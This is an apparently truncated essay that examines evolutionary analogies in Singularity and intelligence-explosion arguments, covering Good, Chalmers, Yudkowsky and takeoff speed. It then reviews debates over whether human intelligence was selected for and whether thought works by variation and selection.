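# Human Intelligence as a Product of Natural Selection, and the Evolutionary Analogy in Singularity Arguments

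## The Singularity argument and its appeals to evolution

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines become better than people at designing machines. Each generation of machines would then build a more capable one, and machine intelligence would quickly rise far beyond the human level. People who expect this often argue that since evolution produced the human mind without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce minds too, and faster. Critics also appeal to evolution, pointing out that before AI, natural selection had produced every intelligence on Earth, and none had been deliberately designed by a lesser intelligence.

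In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three meanings of the word "singularity": a loose one (ever faster technological change with unpredictable results), a strict one (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and a moderate one (runaway growth of intelligence through a mechanism that the statistician I. J. Good described in the 1960s). He treats the moderate meaning as the core one, and the disputes about evolution mostly concern it.

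### Good's argument

The original argument takes up only a few lines of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). In steps, it runs like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
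4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century was out, which nobody did.)

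Step 4 leaves a gap, because a machine might design better than people do and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers fills it as follows. Suppose people build a machine, M1, that is more intelligent than any of them and therefore a better designer. M1 can then design something more intelligent than the best machine people could design. Since people designed M1, it is no more intelligent than that best machine, so M1 can design a machine more intelligent than itself, M2. The same reasoning applies to M2, and the chain continues for as long as each machine does what it is capable of doing.

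The chain does not specify how large each step must be. If the gains on some scale of intelligence were 10, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, every machine would be more intelligent than its predecessor, but the total gain would never exceed 20. The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this objection to Chalmers's argument. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that his version stipulates a minimum gain at every step. This answers the formal objection, but one can still doubt, as Chalmers accepts, that real machines would keep achieving that minimum.

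The chain doesn't determine how long this would take either. Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and they disagree about how long it would last and how smooth it would be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it happens within minutes, hours or days and moderate if it takes months or years, and he considers it highly likely to be one or the other. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calculates the growth this would require. Intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2 percent a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years. In one of Bostrom's models, it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks nobody has produced strong enough evidence for growth of that kind. The economist Robin Hanson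 and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have argued about takeoff at the greatest length, began their debate in late 2008.

Some of the more dramatic forecasts rest on a separate idea, which Chalmers calls a speed explosion. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4). Physical limits would stop the series at some point. A speed explosion is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since machines can become faster without becoming more intelligent, and vice versa.

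Good's argument does not use evolution. He assumes that an ultraintelligent machine already exists and considers what it could do. He mostly looked to the brain as a model for how such a machine might come about. He guessed, without giving evidence, that doubling the cost would "fairly probably" be enough to get from ordinary human ability to ultraintelligence. Later writers looked to evolution for evidence on questions like these.

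### Natural selection and adaptation

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) lists three ingredients of Darwin's theory: variation, inheritance and selection. Through natural selection, heritable variants that reproduce more become more common. For example, in any population of fish, some are slightly more streamlined than others. These fish spend less energy on swimming, catch a little more food and escape predators a little more often, so on average they leave more offspring, which inherit their shape. After many generations most of the population has that shape, and new variants that are even more streamlined start from there.

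A fish's streamlined body is an adaptation, a trait that exists because it helped the fish's ancestors reproduce. Biologists sometimes say that such a trait is "designed" for swimming, meaning only that natural selection shaped it for that function, without any plan or intention. Edge's *Unintelligent Design* lists the bullet shape of fish alongside wings, the opposable thumb and human reasoning, and adds that such adaptations are far from optimal by an engineer's standards.

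Any process that generates variants, tests them and keeps some works by variation and selection, whether the variants are genes, antibodies, brain connections, business plans or computer programs. The process is fully Darwinian if the survivors are also copied and varied again, so that improvements accumulate.

### What evolution is supposed to show

Writers on the Singularity use evolution to support claims about feasibility, power and returns. The same author often makes all three kinds of claim within a few pages, but the evidence for each is different.

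The feasibility claim is that engineers can build a human-level mind because evolution already has. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, trace it to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared AI researchers with the pioneers of aviation. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and in Moravec's view animal and human brains do the same for intelligence. Chalmers gives a more formal version. The claim does not assume that engineers must copy the route evolution took. It supports only the arrival of human-level AI, so someone could accept it and still expect progress to stall there or continue very slowly.

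The power claim is that an intelligence better than the human one should find good designs faster than people do, just as people find them far faster than natural selection does. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who introduced the term "singularity", argued this way in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*. Natural selection has to try everything out in the world, whereas people can work out in their heads what a design would do before building it, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such mental trials at much higher speed would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals.

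The power claim presupposes that evolution and thought are comparable, and the fullest account of how to compare them is Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky treats both as "optimization processes", processes that hit very small targets in a very large space of possibilities. He gives the example of a car. If its parts were put together at random, the chance of getting anything that could carry a passenger would be minute. A process that reliably produces cars is therefore doing a lot of optimization, and the improbability of cars under random assembly gives a rough idea of how much. Human designers aim at cars because people want to travel. Natural selection has no wants, but it reliably produces organisms that are good at reproducing, and those are just as improbable. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this description is approximate, since neither people nor evolution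 pursues one consistent goal.

He uses this common measure to compare natural selection with human intelligence. Natural selection needs hundreds of generations to do much, and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Most animal brains never rivaled natural selection as designers. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can work out how to build the other's structure, and whatever a cat learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies. Human brains, by contrast, produce an enormous range of things, and language and writing let the results accumulate.

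Yudkowsky then adds a step that Vinge's argument lacks. Selection has produced ever more complex organisms, but organisms have hardly ever changed the way selection works (he allows a few exceptions, such as sex, cells and DNA). Science has likewise produced ever more knowledge without rewriting the human brain. In both cases the products improved while the process behind them stayed almost fixed. An AI able to redesign its own program would improve the process as well, which is called recursive self-improvement. If Yudkowsky is right about this, the past record of either evolution or technology is a poor guide to its speed. He also grants that a system too weak to improve itself much would make no real progress, and he calls the whole comparison "mere analogic reasoning". That concession matters because neither of his historical examples shows a process thoroughly rebuilding itself.

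The returns claim concerns how much ability each further improvement adds. A natural objection to Good's chain is that improvements get harder, so that a machine might need exponentially more redesign for each equal gain in intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that selection pressure on hominids was roughly constant, yet they did not need exponentially more time for each increment on the way to modern humans. A related argument is that the small biological change from apes to humans had vast effects. He sees the same disproportion among modern humans, arguing that a few minor genetic quirks separate Einstein from everyone else and that no amount of training in good reasoning closes the gap. Of the claims made from evolution, the returns claim bears most directly on takeoff speed. It also depends on the most specific facts, about what selection acted on in human ancestors and how steadily.

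### The objection and the reply

The objection starts from the fact that natural selection has no intelligence yet produced "the only version of intelligence currently available to us", as the blog post *Explaining intelligence* (2009) puts it. On this view, there was no precedent for an intelligence designing a better one, and intelligence may not even be the main source of new designs. Kruel (2011) goes further in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, arguing that human thought also depends on luck whenever it arrives at something really new.

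The reply is that organisms use variation and selection mainly as a fallback. According to Erden, a body grows well-tuned structures to meet predictable needs, but generates many variants and keeps what works when it can't know the right response in advance, as with an unfamiliar infection. If human thinking works the same way, people use trial and error only when they have no ready-made method for solving a problem, so the role of selection in thought is no reason to doubt what a better designer could do.

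### Three senses of "produced by selection"

Both sides say that selection produces intelligence, but they do not always mean the same thing by it. *Explaining intelligence* borrows from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann the idea that biological evolution, the individual mind and human civilization are all complex adaptive systems. The parallel may well be sound, but it also makes it easy to move from a claim about one system to a claim about another without noticing.

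In one sense, human intelligence is a product of natural selection because selection built the human brain over many generations. Hardly anyone in this debate denies this. *The Selfish Machine* argues that even if aliens had been designed by other aliens, the chain of designers would almost certainly lead back to natural selection. But how something originated does not settle how it works. For example, selection built the eye, but the eye forms an image by bending light, without any selection taking place inside it.

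In another sense, the claim is that an individual mind works by generating variants and keeping some, so having an idea resembles evolution on a small scale. Erden leans towards this view. Growing brains form more connections between nerve cells than they need and then prune the weak ones, and he concludes that variation and selection inside the body underpin intelligence itself. Pruning is evidence about how a brain gets its wiring, but it does not show that a person working through a proof or planning a journey generates and selects thoughts in the same way.

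The remaining sense is cultural. People try out tools, theories and companies, most of them fail, and others copy and modify the ones that succeed. *Explaining intelligence* gives the example of the iPhone, which it attributes less to a flash of genius than to a long run of small trial-and-error advances in many fields. This kind of selection doesn't depend on any particular view of how minds work, because the market would have sorted the variants whether engineers reasoned their way to them or stumbled on them.

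The feasibility claim requires only the origin sense. If an unthinking process was enough to make a mind, then making one does not require a mind greater than ours, however the brain works. The power claim also requires the origin sense, because it compares evolution and thought as ways of producing designs, but the operation sense could weaken it. If thinking were blind trial and error inside the head, its advantage over evolution would be largely speed. The returns claim requires a stronger version of the origin sense, in which selection acted specifically on intelligence and at a fairly even rate. The cultural sense could weaken this claim too, because the more human success is due to ideas accumulated over centuries, the less of it can be credited to the change in the brain.

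The objection's point about precedent uses the origin sense, Kruel's point about luck uses the operation sense, and the suggestion that intelligence is not the main source of innovation draws on both evolution and culture. The reply addresses only the operation sense, in bodies as well as minds. Someone could accept the reply and still hold that no mind has ever existed without natural selection somewhere in its history.

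## Was human intelligence selected for?

Everyone in this debate agrees that natural selection shaped the human brain. Researchers disagree about whether it favoured general intelligence, the ability to reason about almost any kind of problem. Brains may have grown because better all-round reasoners left more children, or for some narrower reason, with general intelligence as a side effect.

Fossil braincases show fairly clearly that the brain grew during human evolution, but they can't show what our ancestors used it for. Australopiths, early relatives of modern humans, had brains slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. According to González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, brain size has tripled since then, over about four million years, and is now more than five times that expected for an animal of human size.

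### Adaptations, by-products and exaptations

A trait is an adaptation if it helped ancestors reproduce, even if it is useless today. *Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths 1999) gives the example of the human appendix, an adaptation from a time when human ancestors still needed to digest cellulose. The blink reflex is an adaptation that still protects the eye.

A by-product exists only because it comes along with something that selection favoured. Blood is red because haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, is red, and the colour itself gave no advantage. An exaptation is a trait that arose for one function, or for none, and later took on another. The palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term in 1982. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any of them fly. These categories can overlap over time, since selection reshaped feathers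 for flight once animals were flying with them.

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, set out the criteria for identifying an adaptation in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002). The trait must have many features that suit it improbably well to a problem its bearers' ancestors faced, chance alone must be unlikely to have produced those features, and the trait must not be better explained as a by-product of something else. The eye easily meets these criteria, but it is hard to say which ancestral problem general intelligence solves. If the answer is "all of them", it becomes very difficult to check how well its features fit the problem, and that fit is the main evidence for an adaptation.

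### Dedicated and improvisational intelligence

Cosmides and Tooby think that the word "intelligence" covers two abilities. One is dedicated intelligence, the ability to solve a particular set of problems that ancestors faced repeatedly. Desert ants and male mice both show it, and neither has to understand what it is doing. A desert ant wanders far over ground with few landmarks in search of food, then runs straight home, because its nervous system has kept a running total of the distances and directions it has travelled. Male mice often kill pups that are not their own. Mating starts a neural timer that counts the days of a typical pregnancy, and the male stops killing pups several days before his own could be born.

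Improvisational intelligence adds the ability to exploit conditions that are temporary, local or new. The !Kung San hunters of southern Africa, for example, tip their arrows with poison from a single local species of beetle that is toxic only as a larva. No one could have inherited this technique as an instinct, because many people live where there are no such beetles, many have never used arrows, and many don't hunt. The hunters combine several local facts into a way of getting meat. A bison, by contrast, finds and judges grass in much the same way wherever bison live. Improvisation also gives people a large advantage over their prey, which can evolve new defences only over many generations, while hunters can change their methods within a season.

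Cosmides and Tooby find it puzzling that any species can improvise, even more than that such a useful ability isn't common. A gene variant spreads through a whole species only if it keeps helping its carriers reproduce, over many generations and across most of the places where the species lives. Selection can therefore adapt organisms only to conditions that recur. A truly new problem has never come up before, so it is hard to see how selection could have prepared anyone for it.

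Colour vision shows that an adaptation can fail outside the conditions in which it evolved. Daylight has varied in the same ways throughout human evolution, and the visual system corrects for these changes. A banana looks yellow at both noon and sunset, even though at sunset it sends more red light than yellow to the eye. The correction fails under sodium lamps, a recent invention that makes red, green and blue cars all look muddy brown.

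Cosmides and Tooby also argue from computation that general-purpose reasoning is weak and that most of the mind's power comes from specialised systems with knowledge of their subject built in. The fewer assumptions a reasoner makes, the more possibilities it has to consider, and their number grows quickly. Ten options at each of six steps make a million sequences. Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, went further, claiming that there could be no master algorithm for general intelligence. That claim looks much weaker now that large neural networks, which all learn by much the same general method, write software and prove theorems. They do need huge amounts of data, which fits the milder point that a learner without built-in knowledge has to get it from somewhere. The puzzle about recurrence remains whether or not the stronger claim is true.

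Cosmides and Tooby offer a tentative answer and suspect that nobody yet has a complete one. They start with a bundle of specialised systems, which together can handle far more than any one of them. These systems can also describe the same thing in many ways. A man is a physical object, an animal, somebody with beliefs, somebody's son and a possible mate, and evolved systems deal with each of these. A situation can therefore be a new combination of familiar elements. If this is right, people should get stuck when the elements themselves are new, and Cosmides and Tooby think they do.

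Improvisers also need to keep track of where their information holds. It is useful to know that the mushrooms here are edible, but someone who relies on that three miles away could die. Cosmides and Tooby propose that the mind has a "scope syntax", a system that tags information with where, when or according to whom it is true, and has rules for using tagged information. The system also keeps people from mistaking what they imagine for fact. A parent can picture a knife at the edge of the counter, work out that the baby would reach for it and get hurt, and move the knife, without believing that the baby has been hurt.

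This account makes improvisation less mysterious, because selection could have built each part. It does less to explain why other animals with plenty of specialised systems never came to improvise as people do. Cosmides and Tooby point to the drawbacks and say that only one lineage in four billion years met the right conditions, but this describes the rarity more than it explains it.

### What recurs in a new problem

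Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, looks for recurrence at a more abstract level. On this view, no problem is new in every respect. Koenigshofer writes any problem as

E = I + n

where n stands for the details, which may never occur again, and I for relations that turn up in nearly every problem. The relations are causality, covariation (one kind of event tends to go with another) and similarity. Over many generations the details keep changing, so selection can't adapt a species to them. The relations stay the same, so it can. General intelligence would then be a set of adaptations to these relations, each as specialised as the ant's sense of direction, but useful almost everywhere.

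Koenigshofer mainly argues against the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa, who holds that general intelligence evolved as an adaptation to novelty itself. One of Kanazawa's examples is a fire that starts when lightning strikes a tree near the camp. Nobody has faced this particular fire before, but Koenigshofer replies that it resembles other fires, that it will destroy what lies in its path, and that water or earth may put it out. Someone who understands those similarities and causes has most of what they need to deal with it.

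Koenigshofer also thinks "adaptation to novelty" is a contradiction in terms, because what is novel does not recur. This inference seems hasty, because new problems can arrive regularly even if each one is different, as infections do. But this regularity would create only the pressure to cope. Any ability selection favoured as a result would still have to work on something the problems had in common, so Koenigshofer's central point still holds.

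The evidence for it comes largely from children. Preschoolers use patterns of covariation to work out what causes what, and toddlers pick up abstract causal relations within a few trials, while other primates find similar tasks very hard even after hundreds. Koenigshofer takes this as a sign that the knowledge is innate. It suggests that humans are unusually ready to notice such relations, though even a toddler has had a year or more of experience to learn from. Another finding counts more directly against Kanazawa. Scores on general intelligence tests predict reasoning both about new kinds of problem and about ones that people have faced throughout their evolution. If general intelligence were an adaptation to novelty, they should predict only reasoning about the new kinds.

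Koenigshofer claims too much in saying this also solves the problem of too many possibilities. Knowing that events have causes rules out very little when a thousand things happened just before the event in question. Relations that every species encounters also can't explain why humans in particular became so intelligent. Koenigshofer accepts this second point and separates the origin of general intelligence from its later growth. General intelligence would have originated long ago, since apes, dogs and crows all show signs of it. Something must have driven its later growth in humans, who stand out for their ability to reason about relations between relations, for example to see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse.

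### What drove the growth of the brain

Large brains use a lot of energy. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, puts the energy needed to maintain brain tissue at 313 megajoules per kilogram per year, compared with 30 for ordinary body tissue. A woman's brain of about 1.3 kilograms therefore uses roughly 400 megajoules a year, or 270 kilocalories a day, even when food is scarce. Something presumably made up for this energy use, or selection would have kept brains smaller.

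The 2026 review *Through Time and Across Traits* summarises the "expensive tissue" hypothesis, which holds that a better diet allowed the gut to shrink and so freed energy for the brain. That would explain how human ancestors could fuel larger brains, but not what they gained from them. Researchers have mainly looked for the benefit in the difficulty of getting food, social life and the choice of mates, and some also stress the benefits of learning from others.

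**Ecological accounts** hold that the pressure came from finding, catching and processing food. Comparisons between species give this some support. Dornhaus notes in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"* that animals with varied diets tend to rely more on learning, especially those that have to work to extract their food. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title for a largely asocial group, so social life is clearly not essential for a large brain. But Dornhaus also points out that many other large mammals live on the African savannah, and none has become nearly as intelligent as humans.

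**Social accounts** hold that the pressure came from other people, who could be allies, rivals or cheats. This pressure could reinforce itself. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (2025) describes how animals that use their wits in relationships change one another's social environment, which opens up new evolutionary paths. Primates that live in larger groups seem to have a larger cortex, but Dornhaus reports that group size predicts cognition poorly in carnivores, birds and insects. Cosmides and Tooby doubt that social competition fully explains human intelligence, because the practical knowledge of hunter-gatherers sets people apart from other animals about as much as their social skills do. They add that some autistic people find it hard to tell what others want but reason very well about machines, which suggests that the two abilities are at least partly separate.

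**Sexual selection.** Dornhaus favours the idea that intelligence is "the peacock's tail of primates", a burdensome trait that spread because it impressed mates. This would explain why the brain grew so fast, why no close relative has anything like it and why its survival benefits are hard to find. But *Explaining sex* objects that ornaments of this kind normally belong to males, and women have the same brains as men. *The Placental Steroid Hypothesis of Human Brain Evolution* (2025) also reports that sex differences are smaller in modern humans than in other primates and extinct human relatives. Mate choice by both sexes would weaken the objection. Still, Dornhaus argues mostly that the other explanations are inadequate, which is weak support for this one.

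The evidence for all these accounts is limited because human-level intelligence evolved only once, so there is nothing to compare it with. Whatever enlarged the brains of octopuses or monkeys need not have enlarged ours. Correlations also don't show which way the causation runs. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out that large groups might select for large brains, but brains that grew for some other reason might also make large groups possible.

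They therefore recommend building models of how brains grow and evolve, and checking them against fossils. In González-Forero's model, each female gets energy by solving problems, alone, with a partner or in competition with others. A larger brain supports more skill, more skill brings in more energy, and the energy goes into her brain, her mature ovarian follicles (which hold the eggs) and the rest of her body. Human-sized brains evolve when 60 percent of the problems are ecological, 30 percent cooperative and 10 percent contests between groups, provided that further learning remains useful at high levels of skill. Arms races between individuals do not produce stable brains of human size, given how much energy brains need. Cooperation favors smaller brains, because individuals can rely on their partners' skills.

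The surprise is that selection in this model never acts directly on the brain. Survival is the same for everyone, and fertility depends only on the number of mature follicles. Leaving out a scaling factor, the change in brain size is

Σ (covariance of brain size with follicle count at each age × effect of that follicle count on fitness)

If the covariances were zero, brain size would not evolve at all. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call it a by-product of selection for fertility.

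This sense of "by-product" is much broader than the one that covers the redness of blood. In the model, brains and follicles vary together at least partly because skill brings in the energy that follicles need. Larger brains therefore help their owners reproduce, which would make them adaptations by the usual definition. A bird's wings would also count as by-products in a model where fitness depended only on the number of eggs.

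The percentages are also weaker evidence than they look, because the modellers searched for the mix that best reproduced real brain and body sizes. The model's paths to those sizes fit less well. In the model, Neanderthal brains reach their full size far too early, and the brains of *Homo habilis*, an early human species, swing between 400 and almost 1,000 grams. An earlier study, which assumed that selection on other traits didn't matter, concluded that selection must have acted on brain size directly.

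The ecological account probably has the best support, but the question is still open. Yudkowsky's argument about human ancestors supports the returns claim only if much of the selection pressure on them was for intelligence. Nobody has shown that it was, let alone that this pressure was constant.

### Algebra

The selection pressure for human intelligence, whatever it was, had nothing to do with algebra. Most people who have ever lived never solved an equation, and those who did probably didn't have more children because of it. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, was puzzled that people had a talent for mathematics when their ancestors had no use for it.

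Algebra also lacks the usual marks of a dedicated intelligence. Cosmides and Tooby, following the psychologist Steven Pinker, say that such an ability develops in all normal people without conscious effort or formal teaching, and that people use it without being aware of its rules. Speaking one's native language grammatically fits this description well. But algebra takes years of schooling, many people never master it, and teachers have to spell out the rules.

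Cosmides and Tooby's account of improvisation suggests how people can do algebra. Improvisers often have to pursue goals that are worthless in themselves, as the masked hero Zorro does when he plays the fool to keep his identity secret. A mind that can take on such goals can, as a by-product, take on almost any goal, including finding the value of *x*. To solve 3*x* + 5 = 20, one supposes that some number *x* satisfies the equation, works out what follows (3*x* = 15, so *x* = 5) and remembers which steps depend on the supposition. The parent who imagines the knife on the counter does something similar. Koenigshofer's account adds the ability to see that 7*y* + 2 = 16 is the same kind of problem, although every number in it is different.

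This story is plausible, though nobody has yet traced algebra to particular evolved systems. It has a good precedent in human hands, to which Koenigshofer compares general intelligence. Hands evolved for grasping and manipulating things, and people now use those same abilities to drive cars and type.

The archaeological record also suggests that many uses of human intelligence came late. According to Dornhaus, the braincase expanded greatly over the last two million years, but a truly human variety of tools, along with jewellery and signs of ritual, appeared only about 50,000 years ago. Other estimates put this as early as 250,000 years ago, and much clever behaviour leaves no trace. Writing, algebra and engineering are far more recent.

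Tooby observes that evolution kept the brain's programs only to the extent that they guided behaviour in ways that produced descendants. Selection therefore never acted on the ability to do algebra or design machines, and one can't work out the limits of human intelligence from what it evolved to do. Success at one new task also doesn't guarantee success at another. The human brain can learn algebra, for example, but it misjudges colours under sodium lamps, which were also new to it.

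## Does thinking itself work by variation and selection?

People solve equations that none of their ancestors ever saw. One possible explanation is that a kind of selection also happens in the brain, over seconds or hours instead of generations. Calvin (1994), in *The Emergence of Intelligence*, traces this idea to the psychologist William James, who suggested in the 1870s that ideas compete in the brain and the fittest win.

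Part of the appeal of the idea that thinking works by variation and selection is that it needs no inner designer. If someone intelligent inside the head had to choose intelligent behaviour, we would have to explain that person's intelligence too. The psychologist David Rosenbaum, whose proposal appears in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, therefore describes the mind as a population of simple neural systems that compete and cooperate "with no one in charge".

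Supporters of the idea disagree about whether the things that vary are ideas, groups of neurons, patterns of firing or imagined actions. They also disagree about what does the selecting and whether anything gets copied, as a fully Darwinian process requires.

### Ideas as blind trials

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave the view its best-known form in 1960, calling it "blind variation and selective retention". As quoted in *The structure of creative cognition in the human brain*, his conditions for innovation were "a mechanism for introducing variation, a consistent selection process" and a way to preserve and reproduce the selected variations. In thinking, the variants are ideas. The thinker checks them against the problem and remembers the ones that pass, so that later ideas can build on them.

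Campbell claimed that new ideas are "blind", meaning that they do not arise because they are going to work. They may still come in some order and for some reason, so blind does not mean random. Similarly, someone with an unfamiliar bunch of keys may try them systematically from left to right, even though that order has nothing to do with which key fits.

*Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* traces his picture of the process to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who imagined ideas as hooked atoms hanging on a wall. Working on a problem shakes some loose, and they keep colliding after the thinker has turned to something else, until two hook together in a useful way. This picture already includes some guidance, since the thinker's first efforts determine which atoms start moving.

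Campbell inferred that people have a better chance of a productive innovation when they make more trials and vary them more. This is probably true, but it is weak evidence that the trials are blind, because an archer who aims carefully is also more likely to hit the target with fifty arrows than with five.

### Groups of neurons

The biologist Gerald Edelman looked for selection in the brain's wiring. His theory, which Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, summarises, has three parts:

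1. As the brain develops, cells divide, migrate, branch and die in ways that genes control only loosely. Every individual ends up with a huge stock of slightly different local circuits, or neuronal groups, each made up of hundreds to thousands of strongly connected neurons.
2. Experience then strengthens some connections and weakens others. Circuits that responded well to a signal become more likely to respond to similar signals later.
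3. Different areas of the brain constantly exchange signals in both directions, which Edelman calls reentry. This links, say, the colour, shape and movement of a ball into a response to one object.

Edelman's best direct evidence came from cats. When a cat watched a moving bar, neighbouring neurons in its visual cortex fired in a common rhythm of about 40 cycles per second, which stopped when the bar disappeared. In other experiments, neurons in the two halves of the brain fired in synchrony until researchers cut the connections between them. These results support the existence of neuronal groups and of signalling between them, but they don't show that groups compete or that the better ones win.

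The theory also lacks reproduction, as Edelman acknowledges, because a successful neuronal group becomes stronger but has no offspring. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, wrote that he could find no worthwhile analogy between natural selection and what Edelman described. According to *Representing Grandma* in the London Review of Books, Crick renamed the theory "neural Edelmanism". The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod read the same book and thought the analogy was sound.

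Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, explain the disagreement by distinguishing two meanings of "selection". The broader one comes from the theorist George Price, whose equation, in simplified notation, reads

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is some trait, w is the success of whatever has the trait, and a bar marks an average. The first term on the right is positive when things with more of the trait are more successful. The second covers changes within the things themselves. The equation does not require anything to reproduce, and Price remarked that it applies to tuning a radio as readily as to biological evolution. It fits Edelman's theory if z is a feature of a neuronal group's wiring and w is how likely the group is to become active again.

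The narrower meaning comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith. By his definition, a unit of evolution must multiply, its copies must resemble it, and the copying must sometimes introduce differences. Fire multiplies but has no inheritance, so it never becomes better adapted. Edelman's neuronal groups don't multiply, so Fernando and colleagues conclude that he described selection but that the name "neural Darwinism" is a mistake.

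Price's sense is too broad to support the claim that thinking resembles evolution in any interesting way, because it also covers careful reasoning from evidence. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E, has the same form as a basic equation for the spread of types in a population:

new probability of H = old probability × P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

new share of a type = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness

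Suppose a doctor considers two illnesses equally likely, and a test result is four times as likely under the first. If these are the only possibilities, their probabilities become 80 and 20 percent. If two strains of bacteria are equally common and one leaves four times as many descendants, they reach the same proportions in a generation. In that sense the doctor is "selecting" a diagnosis, but nobody would call that blind trial and error. Neither formula adds an illness or a strain that was missing at the start.

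Fernando and colleagues showed that copying makes a practical difference, using a simulated robot that had to steer towards a white triangle and ignore a white rectangle under changing light. Each search method got 8 million evaluations. When control programs competed and the better ones were copied, the search got a perfect score of 1.0 in every run. With copying switched off and everything else unchanged, the average was 0.38. They don't suggest that brains develop this way, and copying may bring no advantage on easier problems. If the brain selects without copying, it lacks much of what makes evolution effective at hard searches.

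### Firing patterns that copy themselves

The neurophysiologist William Calvin tried to show that thinking does involve copying. His requirements for a Darwinian process include the usual copying, variation and selection, as well as competition among variants for limited space. Species and the immune system meet these requirements, and Calvin proposed that thoughts do too.

In his model, a thought is a pattern of firing in a few hundred neurons within about a millimetre of one another. The pattern can copy itself into the neighbouring patch of cortex, and repeated copying spreads it like a design on wallpaper. When someone chooses between an apple and a banana, two patterns compete for space in the cortex, and the person reaches for the apple once there are enough "apple" copies to trigger the movement. The "banana" pattern may persist in the background, vary, and return later as a new thought.

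This theory meets the strict definition, and gains would accumulate, but it has little experimental support. Calvin's mechanism needs a ring of activity around certain neurons, and Fernando and colleagues report that nobody has found one or built a working model of his proposal. In the mechanism they propose, one small circuit copies another's wiring based on the timing of the other's signals. They used it to evolve networks of 20 to 30 neurons in simulations. There are also experimental hints that one neuron can take over another's pattern of inputs. Their answer to whether true units of evolution exist in the brain is "we do not know". *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics*, a later modelling paper, still listed neuronal copying as not shown by experiments.

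*Breeding novel solutions in the brain* reports that experiments support the pruning of connections during development, but Edelman's generation described this pruning as a single round of variation and selection, however many years it takes. A person working on a problem over an afternoon would need many fast rounds.

Calvin's examples are also easier to explain without evolution than he suggests. Choosing an apple over a banana requires two known options to compete, but no new variants. His better example is deciding what to cook from whatever is in the fridge, where the cook has to put the options together first. He adds that Darwinian processes may be only "the frosting on the cognitive cake" and that much thinking may be routine or follow rules.

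### Trials in an inner model

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's version, best known from *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), does not depend on any particular brain mechanism. He imagines a series of creatures. Darwinian creatures have fixed behaviour, and the ones with the wrong behaviour die. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out different actions and repeat those that bring a reward. Popperian creatures try actions in imagination first, which, as the philosopher Karl Popper put it, "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools for thinking that others have made, such as words and diagrams.

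The series makes thought look like a safer continuation of natural selection. Candidate actions vary, and the thinker uses an inner model of the world to reject the bad ones. A single decision doesn't require copying anything, although people can keep improving the model and pass on their thinking tools.

But the inner model also makes thinking less like natural selection. It must contain a good deal of information about the world to rule out bad actions, and that information can also help to suggest which actions to try. Someone moving a sofa through a narrow door can see that the sofa is too wide and start by turning it on its end, rather than imagining arbitrary positions and rejecting the ones that fail.

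### Ideas that are close to random

The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel makes a stronger claim than any of these, suggesting in *Infinite Stupidity* (2011) that the brain's way of generating ideas "might be pretty close to random" and that most of the sorting happens unconsciously. Ideas seem well formed when they reach us because we never notice the failures. Other people then copy the best ideas, so improvements accumulate across a society even if most of its members invent nothing.

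Pagel has two main arguments. First, nobody designing the first bow knew what would make a better one, and when people know nothing about the space they are exploring, random attempts may be the best strategy. Second, Einstein said he was merely more curious than other people. Pagel suggests that perhaps curiosity means trying more ideas, and that perhaps, among a billion people who each have a tiny chance of a great idea, someone is bound to have one.

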